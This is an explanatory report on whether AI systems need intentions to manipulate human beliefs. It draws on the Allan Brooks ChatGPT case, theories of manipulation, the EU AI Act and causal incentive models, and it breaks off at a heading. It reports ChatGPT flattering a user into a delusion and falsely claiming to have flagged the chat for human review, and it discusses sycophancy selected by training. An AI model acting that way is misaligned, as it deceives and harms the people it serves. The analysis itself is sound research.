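# Unbounded AI systems and whether a model needs intentions to influence human beliefs

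## What the question asks and what an unbounded AI system is

An AI system influences a person whenever its outputs change what the person believes. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do this constantly, mostly by answering questions correctly. They run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Researchers disagree about why a model produces a reply that changes somebody's mind. Someone may have asked for that effect. The model may be repeating a pattern from the text it learned from, or training may have favoured replies that happen to have the effect, or the model may work out what a reply will do to the reader and choose it for that reason. This matters for safety because many accounts of an AI catastrophe include a system that deliberately talks people into things. If a system can influence people without deliberating, a search for scheming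 systems will miss some of the danger.

### A belief about mathematics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Within three weeks he believed he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from August 2025, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours, during which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

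Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times and was reassured every time. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that on 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop, and its answer included "No, I'm not role-playing". He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He stopped believing the theory on 24 May, when he described it to Google's chatbot Gemini as a neutral hypothetical and Gemini replied that the chance of it being true was close to zero. Some days earlier, after a more leading prompt, Gemini had answered that a working theory would make him a modern Einstein. Brooks is now suing OpenAI. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* describes a similar complaint from July 2026 over GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired that February.

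### How a language model learns

Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model is given an enormous collection of human writing and predicts, at each point, what comes next. If it gave the true next piece of text a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. This trains the model to imitate human writing, and the penalty doesn't measure how the text affects a reader.

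A model that imitates text can still learn a good deal about purposes, because the people who wrote the text had them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next words can infer what sort of author probably wrote the passage so far, including that author's goals. That inference then shapes the continuation much as an author's own intention would. A model can therefore write like someone trying to convince the reader, but this doesn't settle whether the model itself is trying to.

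The second stage adds reward. Human raters compare answers, developers usually fit a second model that predicts the ratings, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use automatic scores, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) notes that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the first stage. Feedback can make a model more accurate. *Artificial Influence* (2023) cites a rise from about 29% to 59% on a test of truthful answers when OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way. Feedback can also teach a model to flatter people if raters prefer flattering answers.

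### One sentence, four sources

On the first night, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". Where could those words have come from?

A person's instruction could produce them. If a novelist had told ChatGPT to play an admiring collaborator and never break character, the sentence would follow that instruction, and the aim behind it would be the novelist's. Neither press account of the case reports that Brooks or OpenAI gave such an instruction.

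They could also be patterns learned from the training data. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, described chatbots as "improv machines" that build on the scene so far. In a story about an overlooked genius, advice to get some sleep would be a weak next line. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, speculated that the urgency and cliffhangers followed the plots of thrillers and film scripts in the training text.

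Selection in training is a third route. Toner pointed out that users tend to like models that praise them, and training on their ratings reinforces that praise. A month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had withdrawn an update so flattering that users complained. Moore thought the cliffhangers might equally reflect optimisation for engagement. Andrea Vallone of OpenAI replied that the company optimises for retention, meaning that users come back regularly, and does not want them to stay for hours. Both engagement and retention depend on how people feel about the conversation.

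The remaining possibility is that ChatGPT planned its reassurance. It would then have represented Brooks as close to giving up, and chosen to reassure him because that would keep him believing. None of the experts the newspaper quotes offers evidence of this, though a transcript cannot rule it out.

One later exchange looks more like planning than the rest. After the illusion broke, ChatGPT repeatedly said it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there who studied the full chats, that ChatGPT had no such ability. The claim reads like a calculated lie to calm an angry customer, but it is also roughly what a customer-service script would say at that point, and an upset user might well rate it highly. ChatGPT's own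 account, that it had learned "to help construct, not to deceive", doesn't settle the question, because the same process generated that account as generated its other messages.

In a small experiment, the newspaper also gave stretches of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with fewer than 20 messages of context, and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. A quirk of one company's model is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the conversation itself strongly influenced the replies. The experiment cannot separate the effects of copied patterns from those of selection, because all three models had gone through both stages of training. To separate them, a researcher has to change one source and hold the others fixed, for example by removing the instruction or changing what earns reward.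 To test for planning, the researcher can change the effect an output would have on the reader and see whether the output changes too.

### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Any change in a person's beliefs that a system's outputs cause, whether or not anyone aimed at it | A map app shows old opening hours, and a shopper believes the store is shut |
| Persuasion | Influence directed at changing a belief or an action; it is rational when it works through reasons and evidence the person can assess | A clinic's chatbot sets out trial results for a parent unsure about a vaccine |
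| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning | A shopping assistant displays a false countdown, and the buyer hurries |
| Deception | Intentionally causing someone to believe a falsehood that the deceiver does not itself treat as true | A bargaining program announces a final offer while its plan includes a better one |
| Intention (functional sense) | Selecting an output because the system represents that output as producing the effect | A program predicts which of two appeals will raise more money and sends that one |
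| Agency | Being such that one would act differently if one's actions had different effects | A delivery robot tries the side door when the front door no longer opens |
| Optimisation pressure | The tendency of training or selection to keep whatever scores well, by whatever route | Raters prefer compliments, and compliments become more common |

Papers define influence, persuasion and manipulation differently, and they usually differ over whether intention is required. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents acting on one another, reserves "influence" for deliberate steering towards an intended outcome, whereas *Artificial Influence* applies even "persuasion" to belief changes that nobody intended. For manipulation, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises exploiting vulnerabilities in judgement, often covertly, while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful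 Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, requires the manipulator to deliberately subvert honesty, transparency and autonomy. A false countdown that a model learned to use in training, without anyone intending it, could therefore count as manipulation under the first account but not the second.

As the table defines them, persuasion and deception both require an aim, and a deceiver aims to produce a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues in which a persuader, unlike a deceiver, acts as though the claim were true. Under this definition, a deceiver can use true statements or leave things out, and making a false statement is not enough to count as deception. The message about human review was false, but whether it was deceptive depends on which source produced it.

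The functional sense of intention is deliberately minimal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition, in which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The paper adds that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not reduce its designers' responsibility. The entry for agency follows a definition by Kenton and colleagues, as reported in the same paper. Both ideas are hard to turn into a test, and this report covers formal definitions of intention later.

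### Bounded and unbounded systems

In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński calls an AI system unbounded when nobody can place a justified upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out its causing a catastrophe. Because the limit must be justified, a system that never hurts anyone may still be unbounded if no one has good grounds for saying what it cannot do. Better evidence could make the same system bounded without a change to its code.

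Something similar has already happened in biosecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any limit based on test results.

A bounded system, by contrast, may have large effects, but they stay inside a chosen domain and obey constraints there. Bagiński pictures a space with one dimension for each capability. A lower threshold marks the combinations that could deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, and a higher one marks those that bring the risk of catastrophe. He calls the region between them the Goldilocks zone. Systems in this zone would be strong in some capabilities and weak in others. For example, his laboratory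 assistant for drug discovery must understand the chemical literature and design experiments, but it must lack both a good model of human psychology, including persuasion, and the engineering skill to copy itself elsewhere. When it is uncertain whether a system is below the upper threshold, he wants people to be able to notice trouble and interrupt it in time.

Bagiński conjectures that such a zone exists. Part of his evidence is that the capabilities of models in early 2025 were uneven. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. He was unsure how long such gaps would last.

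A general chatbot fits this scheme badly. Bagiński calls a domain high-risk when the beneficial capabilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones, and gives psychotherapy as an example. Ordinary conversation seems to be another, since a program that models people well enough to teach or comfort them can probably also mislead them. The limit also has to hold for the whole system, and features outside the model can change it. In Brooks's case, Toner pointed out that ChatGPT remembered earlier chats, so a new conversation did not really start afresh.

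The idea goes back to Adam Shimi's "unbounded atomic optimization", set out in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022). Optimisation here means pushing the world towards a given set of states. It is unbounded when it is finite but has no known limit, and atomic when nobody can interrupt it in practice. Manipulation is one of Shimi's examples. People manipulate each other within fairly clear limits, but if the effort that goes into changing a belief can grow arbitrarily large, no belief is guaranteed to be safe.

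Shimi's definition involves optimisation but does not require a mind with a goal, and he applies it to institutions, animals and economic systems. Bagiński has scheming systems in mind, but his definition mentions only capability. Unboundedness and intention are therefore separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A chess program has intentions in the functional sense, because it selects moves for their predicted effects, but it endangers nobody. A text predictor that plans nothing might still contain knowledge whose worst use no one can put a limit on.

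### Three questions about intention

Three questions are easy to confuse but call for different kinds of evidence: whether influence requires an intention, whether manipulation does, and whether catastrophe does.

Under the definition in the table, influence requires no intention, so the remaining questions are factual ones about how much belief change happens without an intention and through which source. *Artificial Influence* gives the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google had no wish to convince him. It is harder to say whether LaMDA had anything that deserves to be called an intention, and the paper leaves that question open.

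The question about manipulation is partly about how the word is defined and partly about blame. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) holds that a language agent's behaviour can be manipulative without an intent to manipulate, whereas the Google DeepMind definition requires intent. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate an influence when no identifiable human intention accounts for it. The question about catastrophe is whether changes in belief, in enough people or in the right people, could cause irreversible harm that nothing planned.

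Answering yes to one question leaves the others open, because each concerns an intention to do something different. If all influence is deliberate, as *Inter-Agent Influence* claims, then every manipulator intends to influence but need not intend to exploit a weakness. The philosopher Marcia Baron, as Carroll and colleagues report her view, thinks an aim is enough for manipulation if the manipulator is reckless about the means. If manipulation does require an intention, exploiting people's weaknesses unintentionally needs another name, but it does the same damage.

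Even if only a planner could cause a catastrophe, perhaps because only a planner would persist against people trying to stop it, Brooks could still have lost his three weeks to a chatbot that planned nothing. A disaster might also be unintended even if every act of influence behind it was intended, since a thousand firms might each want a sale without wanting the collapse that follows. Shimi includes scenarios like this among the catastrophes his abstraction covers. In Andrew Critch's version, the economy itself does the optimising, and people fail to stop it because they cannot reach the agreement needed to do so.

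## Whether manipulation requires an intention, in philosophy and in law

Calling someone manipulative usually implies that they meant to be, and most philosophers who write about manipulation make intention part of the definition. For a long time this made little difference, because anyone able to manipulate other people had intentions anyway. It matters now because chatbots and recommender systems, the programs that choose what a person sees next on a site such as YouTube, can exploit a weakness in someone's reasoning when it is unclear that anybody, or anything, meant to. A philosopher can deny that this is manipulation, look harder for a person who had the intention, or drop intention from the definition.

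### Accounts that require an intention

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert when the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was influencing them. Covertness separates manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, which takes away the alternatives, because people generally know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. One way to manipulate someone is to deceive them by planting a false belief, but a manipulator can also exploit desires, emotions or mental shortcuts, such as the habit of following the crowd.

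On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because shoppers can see it and it helps them think. A cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because the arrangement relies on a bias and works without diners noticing. Susser and colleagues add that a greater benefit might justify it. Someone who tries to make a friend feel guilty, but so openly that the friend sees the tactic, has attempted manipulation and failed.

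When software is involved, this definition mostly identifies the people using it as the manipulators. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described an ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If an advertiser did use it, the advertiser would be the manipulator and the software would be a tool. A language model could itself be a manipulator only if it chose a reply for its predicted effect, which is intention in the functional sense, and aimed at a weakness rather than exploiting one by chance. ChatGPT's reassurances to Allan Brooks could therefore count as manipulation by the model if it planned them, but the same words would not count if it had copied them from stories or learned them from users' ratings.

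Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, adopts this definition and asks what has to stay hidden. She borrows the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hiding a message's content, as when a film flashes an image too briefly for anyone to notice, and hiding the intent behind it, as when a tobacco company gets influencers to put cigarettes in their posts. For Bělohrad, the hidden intent is what makes an influence manipulative. On that view, a machine without intentions has no intent to hide and so can't manipulate anyone on its own account, however effectively its outputs influence people.

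In Robert Noggle's account, by contrast, the manipulator intends to make the other person go wrong, for example by adopting a false belief or an inappropriate desire. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) illustrates this with a scammer who poses as a relative in text messages and asks for money. The account suits fraud committed with a chatbot, because the person using the chatbot clearly intends to trick the victim.

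Marcia Baron's condition, an aim plus recklessness about the means, requires less. Recklessness in law usually means going ahead despite a known risk. A company would meet the condition if it switched on an optimisation tool, knew that such tools often find exploitative designs and never checked the result, but not if it was unaware of the risk. The condition is harder to apply to a model. A model may have an aim in the functional sense, but recklessness seems to require some grasp of the risk, and a system that has never represented the user's reasoning hasn't disregarded it.

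### A design nobody chose

Suppose a shop wants more sales from its website. It can run an A/B test, in which software shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and records which version sells more. Harry Brignull, who documents deceptive web design, describes tools that run the test and then install the winning version automatically. The winner may resemble one of Brignull's examples, an airline site that preselected a paid seat and put the free option in small print at the bottom. The shop's owner asked only for a page that sold well and may never have looked at the winning version.

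Klenk argues that such a page manipulates its customers even though nobody meant to trick them, so Noggle's condition misses a real case of manipulation. In a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, Klenk uses the same example to argue against intention-based theories in general.

The example is close to a pure case of selection, since nobody asks for the trick and the software plans nothing. But somebody usually writes versions A and B. If a designer drafted the small print hoping that customers would miss it, there was an intention at the start, and the test only determined whether the design survived. The objection to requiring an intention is strongest when software also generates the versions. Reinforcement learning comes close to that, because the language model writes the replies and training reinforces those that earn more reward.

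Someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention can deny that the page manipulates anyone and still condemn it as misleading and exploitative. Or they can attribute the manipulation to the owner, who aimed at sales and didn't care how they came about. Baron's condition allows the second answer if the owner knew of the risk. Klenk also blames the owner's indifference, but he doesn't require the owner to have known of the risk.

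The disagreement is then about whether "manipulation" is the right word for the page. Klenk expects many readers to share his judgement, and they may. But he also says that research on how people ordinarily use the word is in its infancy, and that only the studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis address it directly. Osman and Bechlivanidis found that how serious people judge manipulation to be depends on the context. Intuitions about a single example are therefore weak evidence.

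*Alignment of Language Agents* proposed a broad definition on which trickery, pressure or bypassing rationality would each be enough for manipulation. Klenk objects that such a list covers too much and doesn't explain what its items have in common. He also doubts that a program could apply such a list by scanning text. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. To tell which, one needs to know how the sentence came about, and the usual explanation is the speaker's intention. An account of manipulation that drops intention has to find some other fact about how the influence came about.

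### The case of Daniel

On the simplest account that doesn't require intention, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's rational decision-making, regardless of the influence's history. This definition is far too broad, because people accept most of what a trusted source tells them without weighing it up, and as Klenk observes, ordinary testimony is unlikely to be manipulation. It also leaves out charm and peer pressure, which can manipulate people without bypassing their reasoning.

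"Manipulative Machines" (2022), a chapter by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, considers three ways of making sense of its title. The current concept of manipulation may already apply to machines. It may not apply to them, but there may still be good reasons to group what they do with manipulation. Or philosophers may have to revise the concept to include machines.

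The Cardiff University post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) starts with an imaginary engineer at Instagram. The engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political persuasion extreme-right videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Sympathisers watch because they like the videos, and other people watch because the videos frighten them. The engineer did not foresee this and was not trying to manipulate anyone. It is still tempting to say that the algorithm manipulated its viewers, particularly the frightened ones.

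The difficulty is to say so without also counting innocent bystanders as manipulators. In the same post, Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and feels a sudden, strong desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed what Daniel wants by bypassing his judgement, but nobody thinks the stranger manipulated him, so this kind of influence isn't enough for manipulation.

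Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that a feature or behaviour that tends to bypass people's rational decision-making counts as manipulation only if this tendency is part of why it is there. The Instagram algorithm meets this condition, since it shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. The stranger's face doesn't meet it, because its effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger has that face.

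The condition handles Daniel's case, and it suits language models fairly well because it depends on how a reply came about rather than on what the model had in mind. A flattering reply that became common because flattered users rated it highly can satisfy the condition. So can a reply that a model planned, since its expected effect explains why the model produced it.

It has another problem. A score such as viewing time doesn't measure how a video holds people's attention. If calm and accurate reporting had held them equally well, the algorithm would have shown them that. One could therefore argue that viewing time alone explains why the algorithm showed the videos, and that bypassing anyone's reason played no part. The best answer is to ask whether the videos would have scored as highly with viewers who had stopped to reflect on whether to keep watching. If not, the bypassing was part of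 the explanation. That is at least a factual question, though a hard one to answer for a real system.

The condition also seems to cover cases it was presumably not meant to cover. Babies' large eyes and round faces probably persisted in evolution partly because they prompt adults to provide care without deliberating. Under the post's wording, those features would be manipulative. One could accept that result or limit the kinds of history that count, but the post does neither.

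Copied patterns are the hardest case for this report's question. Suppose a chatbot ends a message on a cliffhanger because the thrillers in its training data do. Novelists write cliffhangers because they keep people reading, so the effect on readers helps explain the chatbot's words indirectly, through thousands of earlier writers. This is true even if nothing in the chatbot's own training rewarded that effect. The condition doesn't specify how far back the explanation can go. It separates selected effects from coincidences, as Daniel's case required, but it needs further limits before it can serve as a definition.

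### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk looks instead at why the influencer uses a particular method. He counts influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. A fraudster who texts a worried parent, for example, uses trickery only because it gets the money, and would happily use another method that worked. Klenk calls this indifference, or carelessness, and compares it to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true.

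The aim need not be anyone's intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), another of Klenk's posts, requires only that the influence not be accidental, and a system's function can meet that requirement. YouTube's recommender exists to keep people engaged, so its effect on their viewing is not accidental. The requirement rules out a stranger's resemblance to Daniel's former partner, which has no such function, but it does not rule out the automated A/B test.

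Klenk's account also drops the requirement of secrecy. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing, and buyers may know why the house smells good. A subscription service may make cancelling so tedious that customers give up, even though they know what it is doing. Klenk counts both as manipulation and treats them as counterexamples to Susser and colleagues. He also objects to the secrecy requirement on moral grounds. If manipulation ends once the victim sees through it, the natural remedy is to train victims to be more alert, when the better remedy may be to restrain the manipulator.

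Klenk admits that his account may make generative AI manipulative by definition. A model might give a clear and correct explanation because raters reward such explanations. The rating then explains the choice of reply, and revealing reasons is only a means to it. If that makes the explanation manipulative, the word "manipulative" no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The account may also be too broad when applied to people. Noggle observed that dressing up for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and doesn't look like manipulation. Yet candidates dress up to make an impression, and rarely to reveal reasons.

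Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A gap would be a sign of indifference. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, a reply meant to give him reasons might have included the fact that no mathematician had checked the work, but ChatGPT praised him. The comparison needs a standard for what revealing reasons involves, and Klenk concedes that nobody has yet specified one in enough detail.

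His 2024 paper also said that models that optimise for effects on users were mostly still to come, on the ground that ChatGPT and similar applications optimised only for text prediction. That was already doubtful, because the same paper describes training on human rankings, which rewards a model for something other than prediction.

The accounts mostly agree about influence that a person orders, but they differ on the sources that involve no plan. The table shows these differences for a misleading and flattering message.

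| Source of the message | Susser and colleagues | Pepp and her co-authors | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's instruction | Manipulation by that person, if it is covert and targets a weakness | Manipulation, if it bypasses the reader's reasoning | Manipulation, unless the aim was to reveal reasons |
| Patterns copied from data | Not manipulation | Depends on how far back the explanation may reach | Manipulation only if the system has a function of affecting readers |
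| Selection in training | Not manipulation by the model | Manipulation, if bypassing reasoning helped it to score | Manipulation, if revealing reasons was not what the reward served |
| Planning by the model | Manipulation, if it is covert and targets a weakness | Manipulation, if it bypasses the reader's reasoning | Manipulation, unless the model chose it to reveal reasons |

All three accounts describe the influencer. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on the person being influenced. In Shakespeare's play, Iago leads Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk imagines a version in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with how Othello came by his belief is still wrong. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the outcome would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him.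 And if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to it. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, in the right sense of "explains", whatever the capacities of the thing that caused it.

On this approach, one could describe what happened to Brooks without deciding what went on inside ChatGPT. The dispute would then be over whether the replies wronged him, and a critic could fairly object that "injustice" is no easier to define than "intention". The approach does explain why accuracy isn't all that matters, since a chatbot that talked someone into a true belief by exploiting their loneliness would still have wronged them.

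### What European law bans

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, while philosophers were still debating manipulation. The Act prohibits a short list of practices outright, and these prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The first, in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter II*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A material change in how people behave must be "the objective, or the effect" of using them. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Finally, this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, according to the copy of the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The German regulator's guidance, the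 Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, treats the conditions as cumulative, so a system that does not meet all of them is outside the ban.

*Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, states that neither the provider of a system nor the organisation deploying it has to intend harm for the Act's prohibition on manipulation to apply. They don't have to intend the change in behaviour either, because it is enough that the system has that effect.

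The word "purposefully" is more awkward, because it describes the technique. On a strict reading, the prohibition wouldn't cover the shop whose automated test installed a deceptive page, since nobody used that technique on purpose. The recital supports a broader reading, because it describes the prohibited systems as using "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" and leaves out "purposefully". Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it, so a court could still take the strict reading.

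The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* announced non-binding guidelines on 4 February 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines apply the ban even where no one intended to manipulate, but set a high threshold for it. The deceptive shop page would probably fall below that threshold regardless of intent, because paying for an unwanted seat is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that learned from ratings to encourage delusions is more likely to meet it.

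European law also differs from Susser and colleagues on secrecy, where it is closer to Klenk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines, based on the Act, describe subliminal techniques as covert by nature, but the prohibition still applies when people know about a technique but can't resist it. The recital also covers manipulative techniques that people are aware of but cannot control.

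The recital leaves companies some protection. It may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company doesn't control and perhaps couldn't reasonably have foreseen. This looks more like a test of negligence than of motive, and companies will find this protection harder to rely on as evidence about a tendency accumulates. For example, a developer that trains on users' approval can no longer plausibly call flattery unforeseeable. The recital also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, and ordinary, lawful advertising.

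The Act's ban concerns behaviour, so a false belief alone doesn't trigger it. Brooks acted on his belief by writing to government agencies and the police, but someone who quietly came to accept the same theory would have made no decision that the ban could cover. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed definitions of manipulative and deceptive techniques that take account of incentives and covertness as well as intent. They also urged lawmakers to cover preferences in addition to behaviour, because each causally influences the other, but Article 5(1)(a) still refers only to behaviour.

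Beliefs do appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which developers sign voluntarily. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. The Code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. "Strategic" suggests that somebody has a plan. Because the Code is concerned with what a model makes possible, the plan can be a user's, and the model need not intend anything. The description is a poor fit for a gradual shift in public belief that nobody directed.

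### Whether the final text answers Cohen

Cohen was writing about the 2021 draft, which was much narrower. It prohibited systems that used subliminal techniques, or exploited groups vulnerable because of age or disability, "in order to" distort behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

She argued that the ban on subliminal techniques was aimed at the wrong thing. The evidence that subliminal messages persuade anyone is mixed, and it is hard to say which messages are subliminal. Machine learning adds the ability to find one person's weaknesses, tailor an appeal to them and refine it from that person's reactions, quickly and without pause. The final text addresses much of this criticism by extending the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, which need not be imperceptible.

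The final version does less to address Cohen's objection about vulnerability. She argued that the draft treated some groups as open to manipulation and everyone else as safe, whereas a system can find a susceptibility in anybody. The final version adds people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, but Cohen had already seen a proposal to add that category and said it didn't affect her analysis. A prosperous adult whose only weakness is wanting to be thought a genius still belongs to no protected group and would have to rely on the general ban on manipulative techniques.

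The final text broadens the harm requirement. The recital now includes financial harm and harm that builds up over time, both of which the draft left out. Damage to an election may still not be covered, since the clause requires significant harm to a person or a group of persons, and it is uncertain whether weakening an institution counts. Cohen also expected it to be hard to prove that an opaque system had caused a particular harm. It still is, and the final text arguably makes it harder, because its test depends on what the person would otherwise have decided.

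The final text resolves her point about intention most clearly, since it doesn't require a company to intend either the change in behaviour or the resulting harm. She had observed in a footnote that the phrase "in order to" left it uncertain whether the company had to intend both or only the change in behaviour.

### Who is responsible

Pepp and her co-authors identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator in their Instagram case, but they hold the company responsible because it should have taken suitable precautions before releasing the algorithm. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can also hold the company responsible, on the grounds that it was negligent even though nobody manipulated the viewers. The two sides agree about who is responsible despite disagreeing about what to call the conduct, which may be why the Act could go ahead without a settled theory of manipulation.

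The choice of concept still has practical effects. Klenk compares a definition of manipulation to a searchlight, which lights up some things and leaves others dark. An engineer who understands manipulation as hidden influence will add a disclosure, while one who understands it as carelessness about reasons will look at what the training rewards. If a model has learned to flatter, the second approach seems more useful, because labeling a reply as written by AI doesn't make it less flattering.

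Arguments of this kind can settle what to call an influence and whom to blame for it, or at least show what each answer implies, but they can't establish that the influence occurs. The cases separate the sources of influence cleanly because each source was chosen in advance. The engineer at Instagram and Daniel are invented, and although automated A/B tests exist, the example shows only that one could arrive at a deceptive page. To learn whether training on approval produces misleading replies, and how much those replies change people's beliefs, researchers have to change the reward and then measure what readers believe.

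## Mathematical models of influence without a plan

Equations and diagrams can establish whether, and under what conditions, training could produce influence that no person or system planned, though they can't establish that a particular chatbot misleads anyone. They also let a theorist exclude instructions, copied patterns and planning to study selection alone, which is hard to do with a deployed system.

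### Selection and planning

Suppose a charity sends out ten versions of a fundraising letter, keeps the one that raises the most money, writes small variations on it and repeats this every month. After a year the letter works very well, perhaps because it makes readers feel guilty. Nobody at the charity needs to have thought about guilt, and the letter contains no description of its readers. Information about them entered the process through their donations and remains only in the letter's wording.

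The charity's method is selection, which generates variants, scores them, and keeps the high scorers. A planner would instead use a model of how donors respond to predict how much each letter would raise, then send the one with the highest prediction. It could choose the guilt-inducing letter without ever having sent one, whereas selection can keep an effect only after some variant has had it.

Reinforcement learning selects in this sense because it makes rewarded replies more likely. It may also produce planners, since a network that models its readers and chooses its replies accordingly could earn high reward. A mathematical model of selection can therefore show that a system could influence beliefs without planning, but it can't rule out that a given system plans.

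### Drawing an incentive

Whether training rewards a system for influencing people depends on the causal steps between the system's output and its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses these steps with causal influence diagrams. The arrows in a diagram run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node stands for a choice the system makes, and a utility node for the score it is supposed to maximise. Structure nodes stand for everything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses.

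In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a program chooses posts for a user and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect what the user clicks, so the choice of posts affects the score partly through the opinions. They call this an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because controlling the opinions is a means of getting clicks.

The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Take a system that already follows a best possible strategy. Leave its actual posts in front of the user, but give the user the opinions they would have formed after seeing some other posts, *d*. If the expected number of clicks changes, opinions matter to the score in their own right. In symbols, there is an incentive on a variable *X* when, for every best strategy and given what the system observes,

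E[*U* with *X* as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the score and E an average over everything uncertain.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to the score that passes through *X*. "Allows" means that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether the actual numbers do or how strong the incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the arrows.

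If posts change opinions but opinions don't affect the score, the system has no incentive to change them, even if every best strategy shifts opinions the same way. This distinction helps separate influence that a model copies from influence that training selects for. In the first stage of a language model's training, the score doesn't depend on a reader, so any influence the model acquires is a side effect of imitation. Once people rate its replies, the score does depend on a reader, because a rater has to read a reply before judging it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about "likes" in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, and conclude that the incentive exists even when the interaction lasts a single step.

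### A recommender that polarises its users

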